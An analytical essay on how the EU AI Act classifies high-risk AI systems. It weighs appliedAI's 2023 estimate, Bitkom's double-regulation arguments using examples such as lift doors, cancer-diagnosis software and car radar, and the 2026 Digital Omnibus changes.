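The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The best-known challenge to this figure came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Its *Empfehlungen für innovationsfreundliche Klassifizierungsregeln in der KI-Verordnung* (2023) classified 106 AI systems from the initiative's public library, using the Commission's proposal and amendments from April 2022. It assessed whether each system was AI, whether the Act applied to it, whether the Act banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

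They found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk systems (42%) and one that was possibly banned. They could not classify the other 42 (40%). The share of high-risk systems was therefore between 18% and 58%, and even the lower figure is above the Commission's range.

But the lower figure depends heavily on how appliedAI built its sample. The library covers ten business functions, with 8 to 14 systems for each, regardless of how common those systems are in practice. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. Without human resources, the high-risk share falls to 10 out of 96, about 10%, which is well within the Commission's estimate. The study also leaves out AI in products and most specialised industrial uses, so it can't give a figure for the whole market. appliedAI also developed its method with partner companies that would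 have to follow the rules and so had an interest in the outcome.

The 42 unclear cases are more informative because they show that people who worked with the text professionally often could not tell what it covered. appliedAI traced this uncertainty mainly to critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. For example, it was unclear whether a company legally required to look for money laundering was acting on behalf of the police, and which definition of critical infrastructure applied.

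The European Commission answers both questions in its 2026 draft, saying that such a company acts on its own behalf and that the EU's directive on critical entities determines which infrastructure counts. The study also predates the adopted filter, which could exempt some of the 19 high-risk systems. Repeating it today would probably produce fewer unclear cases, but the old figures don't show how many of those 42 systems would be high-risk.

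## AI in products and the argument against double regulation

The appliedAI study left out AI in products such as lifts, medical devices and cars. The Act classifies these by a separate rule, and the filter for significant risk does not apply to them. Bitkom's main complaint about this rule was that such products already have to meet their own safety laws, so manufacturers might have to prove the same things twice.

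### From a lift door to a high-risk label

Suppose a lift manufacturer uses one AI system to stop the doors closing on passengers and another to decide which lift goes to which floor. Under Article 6(1), it first checks whether a law in the product-law annex covers lifts, and the EU's Lifts Directive does. It then asks what each AI system is for. The door system prevents injuries, so it is a safety component. The dispatch system only shortens waiting times, so it normally isn't. Finally, the manufacturer checks whether lifts need a third-party conformity assessment. They do, so the door system is high-risk.

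If the AI system is itself the regulated product, as diagnostic software can be, it doesn't matter whether it is also a safety component.

The Digital Omnibus distinguished more clearly between the two lift systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Bitkom had asked for a strict reading of "safety component" a year earlier.

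The effect of a high-risk label depends on which section of the annex lists the product's law. Section A of the 2024 Act listed twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For these products, the Act's duties apply directly, in addition to those in the product's own law. Section B covers cars, tractors, trains, aircraft and marine equipment, among others. For these, the Act only requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing detailed rules under the existing vehicle or aviation laws. Until the Commission does so, a carmaker has no new duties for its high-risk AI.

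### Is an outside check a good measure of risk?

In July 2023, Bitkom questioned whether a product is risky just because it needs a third-party assessment. Its main example was medical devices, which EU law divides into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Bitkom said that three of the four classes need such an assessment, but that only class III devices and class D diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood or tissue) pose the highest risk.

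This shows that the Act's high-risk category is wider than the top class in device law, but not that it is too wide, because a device can be dangerous without being in the top class. Intensive-care ventilators, for example, are usually class IIb. The Commission acknowledged the mismatch in a recital of its 2021 proposal, explaining that a product classed as high-risk under the AI Act is not necessarily high-risk under the law governing that product. It gave the two medical device regulations as examples.

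Bitkom's complaint that the third-party assessment criterion is too formalistic is harder to answer. Many Section A laws let a manufacturer avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. It was unclear whether a product that follows these standards still "requires" a third-party assessment. In the Omnibus, the EU confirmed that manufacturers can still avoid the assessment if the standards they follow also cover the AI Act's requirements. A product can therefore apparently be high-risk even if no outside body examines it, which supports Bitkom's complaint.

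Under the Omnibus, an outside check no longer counts towards a product's high-risk label if the product needs the check only because of risks that don't affect anyone's health or safety, such as some kinds of radio interference.

In January 2022, Bitkom had proposed a broader solution that would keep both conditions in Article 6(1) and add a third, requiring the product's own law to classify the product as high-risk "or an equivalent thereof". This would have relied on risk classifications already made by specialists in each sector. But the Lifts Directive, for instance, has no risk classes, so someone would have had to decide what "equivalent" meant for lifts. The legislators did not adopt the amendment.

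### A cancer-diagnosis assistant that stops learning

The first case in Bitkom's 2022 table is a tool that helps doctors diagnose cancer from MRI scans or stained tissue samples. Its developers train it with machine learning until it performs well enough, then fix the algorithm so it stops learning before it is used. Bitkom argued that the finished tool does not differ substantially from conventional medical software. It would still have been high-risk under the 2021 proposal because it is a regulated product that requires third-party assessment.

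Keeping the algorithm fixed makes the tool easier to regulate, because the outside body examines the same version that doctors use. But it also keeps any mistakes the tool has learned. Suppose the tool finds 95 of 100 tumours in scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 80 of 100 in scans from another make of scanner. It will keep missing those extra 15 until its maker changes it. Conventional software can fail too, but programmers can usually trace the fault to a rule that someone wrote. Here the fault lies in the choice of training data, which the AI Act requires providers to examine and device law does not mention.

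Device law requires clinical evidence that the tool works, and a good clinical study would include several makes of scanner. The two laws are therefore meant to prevent some of the same problems, even though they require different work.

The example also shows that Bitkom's amendment would have been hard to apply. Software that reads MRI scans belongs in class III if a wrong result could lead to death or irreversible harm, which is plausible for cancer. But software that analyses tissue samples to diagnose cancer is normally a class C diagnostic, one class below the top. If only the top classes had counted as high-risk, software for diagnosing cancer could have been high-risk when it read scans but not when it analysed tissue.

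### A radar maker without field data

The table also includes a radar component for cars. An AI algorithm inside it filters the radar signals and does a first plausibility check. The component maker sells it to a larger supplier, whose system uses the processed data to control the car's speed or trigger an emergency stop.

Bitkom was unsure whether the Act would treat the component maker as the provider of a high-risk system. If it did, the maker would have to monitor how the system performed after sale, which it could not do because it receives no data from cars on the road. Bitkom also argued that the risk arises mainly in the design of the whole car, which the component maker does not control.

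The point about data is good, since a duty that a company cannot fulfil protects nobody. The argument about risk is weaker, because if the filter discards the echo from a pedestrian as noise, the braking system may not react, however well the carmaker designed it.

But the proposal would not have imposed this duty on the radar maker. Article 2(2) of the 2021 text exempted high-risk systems in products covered by the vehicle, rail, marine and aviation laws of Section B from everything except an article on the later review of the Act. This weakens all three vehicle examples in Bitkom's table, including the gear shift and the Kalman filter. They would have been high-risk in name, but the duties could have applied to them only through later changes to vehicle law. Bitkom could still worry about what those changes would contain, as it did in 2025.

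For Section A products, the proposal already gave the provider's duties to a manufacturer that sells a product with built-in AI under its own name. The adopted Act also requires the component supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This puts the monitoring duty on a company more likely to have the data.

### One procedure or another law

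Bitkom has warned about overlap since its first paper, in August 2021, when it named two laws that might impose similar duties: the Medical Device Regulation and the draft Machinery Regulation, which the Commission had proposed on the same day as the AI Act. Five months later, Bitkom said that writing the new requirements into each sector's own legislation seemed the most promising approach.

By July 2023, Bitkom had in mind several remedies for double regulation, some more far-reaching than others. The mildest was a single procedure in which a manufacturer would demonstrate compliance with both the AI Act and its product law through the assessment the product law already required, and receive one certificate. Bitkom was concerned that separate certificates could expire on different dates and disrupt sales. It also asked for consistent definitions across the laws and for guidance written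 jointly by the AI Office and the bodies responsible for each sector. Under these remedies, manufacturers would still have had to meet all of the Act's duties.

In a footnote, Bitkom went much further and asked to move the two medical device regulations from Section A to Section B, and to add AI requirements to them when the EU next revised them. It argued that manufacturers already had trouble getting devices, especially innovative ones, onto the market. The move would have exempted AI-based devices from the Act's direct duties until the EU changed device law.

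The Commission's proposal already contained much of the milder remedy. It made the AI requirements part of the product's existing conformity assessment and required a single set of technical documentation. Article 8(2) of the adopted Act also lets manufacturers of Section A products include the Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the procedures they already follow.

Defenders of direct duties can also reply that product laws do not cover the same risks as the AI Act. In the Omnibus, the European Union lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and concludes that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. This conclusion is mostly right but too sweeping, because the Machinery Regulation of 2023 already requires an outside check of safety components that use machine learning and change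 their own behaviour. The Omnibus also acknowledges that applying this regulation alongside the AI Act "might lead to overlaps".

Bitkom has stronger evidence on whether manufacturers could use the combined procedure in practice. In 2025, it pointed out that the bodies that test medical devices were already overstretched, and were neither clearly authorised nor equipped to assess AI. Manufacturers also can't include AI tests in their usual procedure until the tests are settled, and the standards for them were late. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

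### Platforms and fundamental rights

Bitkom made the same argument about two additions that Parliament proposed in 2023, neither of which concerned product safety.

One proposal would have made high-risk the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to choose which user posts to show. Bitkom objected that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their algorithms every year, reduce those risks and give auditors access. This is one of Bitkom's best examples of duplication, because the same company would have had to assess much the same harms twice. Bitkom also argued that a system's risk should not depend on the size of the company using it. This argument is less convincing, because a system that promotes harmful posts does more damage if it reaches 50 million people than if it reaches 5,000.

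The adopted Act leaves recommender systems off the Annex III list. When a very large platform uses other AI that the Act covers, the Omnibus makes the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for checking that AI.

Parliament's other addition was the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which deployers consider, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's rights. Bitkom called this "no-value-adding bureaucracy" that would make deployers confirm what the provider had already found. But a provider cannot know everything about how its customers will use the system. A benefits office, for example, knows which claimants it serves and whether its staff have time to question the software's suggestions.

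The adopted Act keeps the assessment but limits it mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. In 2025, Bitkom proposed replacing it with an expanded version of the assessment that data protection law already requires. The Omnibus makes a smaller change, letting deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap.

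### From adoption to the Omnibus

Bitkom was lukewarm about the finished law. In February 2024, Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024) quoted Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, as saying that the Act in its current form would hardly create more legal certainty. On 21 May, the day the member states gave their final approval, Bitkom president Ralf Wintergerst said in the association's *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024) that the Act left essential questions open. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported his view that whether the Act helped or hindered AI in Germany would depend on how Germany implemented it.

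In June 2025, Bitkom asked the EU to merge the two sections of the AI Act's annex of product laws and treat every product as Section B products were treated. It also wanted a guarantee that the rules for individual sectors would not exceed the AI Act's own requirements. This extended its 2023 request for medical devices to the whole annex.

Bitkom asked the EU to remove vehicle law, which was already in Section B, from the annex altogether. It argued that the EU's approval rules and the technical regulations of the UNECE, a United Nations body whose vehicle rules many countries apply, already covered all relevant aspects of high-risk AI, so separate EU requirements could create trade barriers. The trade argument is reasonable for an industry that exports worldwide. But the rest of the paper recommends Section B as a controlled way of bringing AI requirements into sector law, which is hard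 to reconcile with wanting no such requirements for cars.

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave Bitkom part of what it wanted. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for AI in products, whereas Bitkom had asked for at least 24 months in both cases.

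It also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, describes this as a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028.

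| Product law | 2024 Act | After the Omnibus | Bitkom's request in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Section A | Section B | Section B |
| Medical devices and diagnostics | Section A | Section A | Section B |
| Radio equipment | Section A | Section A | Section B |
| Cars | Section B | Section B | Removal from the annex |

Trade unions and the consumer group BEUC were among the Omnibus's critics. The effect on people who work beside machines depends largely on whether the Commission meets its deadline. If it does, a factory robot should face much the same requirements as before, but in one law instead of two. If it is late, the robot will have to meet only the existing Machinery Regulation, because the AI Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. A delay is a realistic concern, since two deadlines for the standards have already been missed.

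Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side, considering the Act too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real" and mainly a way to gain time. That view of the changes seems about right for most products, but machinery manufacturers will have a single set of rules to follow if the Commission does its part.

On 7 May 2026, hours after the negotiators reached a deal, Dehmel welcomed it in Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) as a good signal for industrial AI and said it avoided duplicate testing and documentation. But Dehmel said the deal fell short of what was possible and necessary, and that the EU should extend the approach for machinery to medical devices and radio equipment. The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe (2026) likewise favours putting the AI requirements for medical devices into device law.

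The Omnibus gives narrower relief to products that remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's duties it will limit because a product's own law already protects people at least as well. This is a better test of double regulation than moving a whole law between sections, because the Commission has to compare the duties one by one. For example, a manufacturer would still have to examine its training data unless device law offered equivalent protection.

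In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of the two medical device regulations that would move them to Section B. Unless that becomes law, the Act's duties will apply directly to new AI-based devices from 2 August 2028. If the maker of the cancer-diagnosis assistant in Bitkom's example sells the first unit before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A tool with a fixed algorithm is well placed to benefit from this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.
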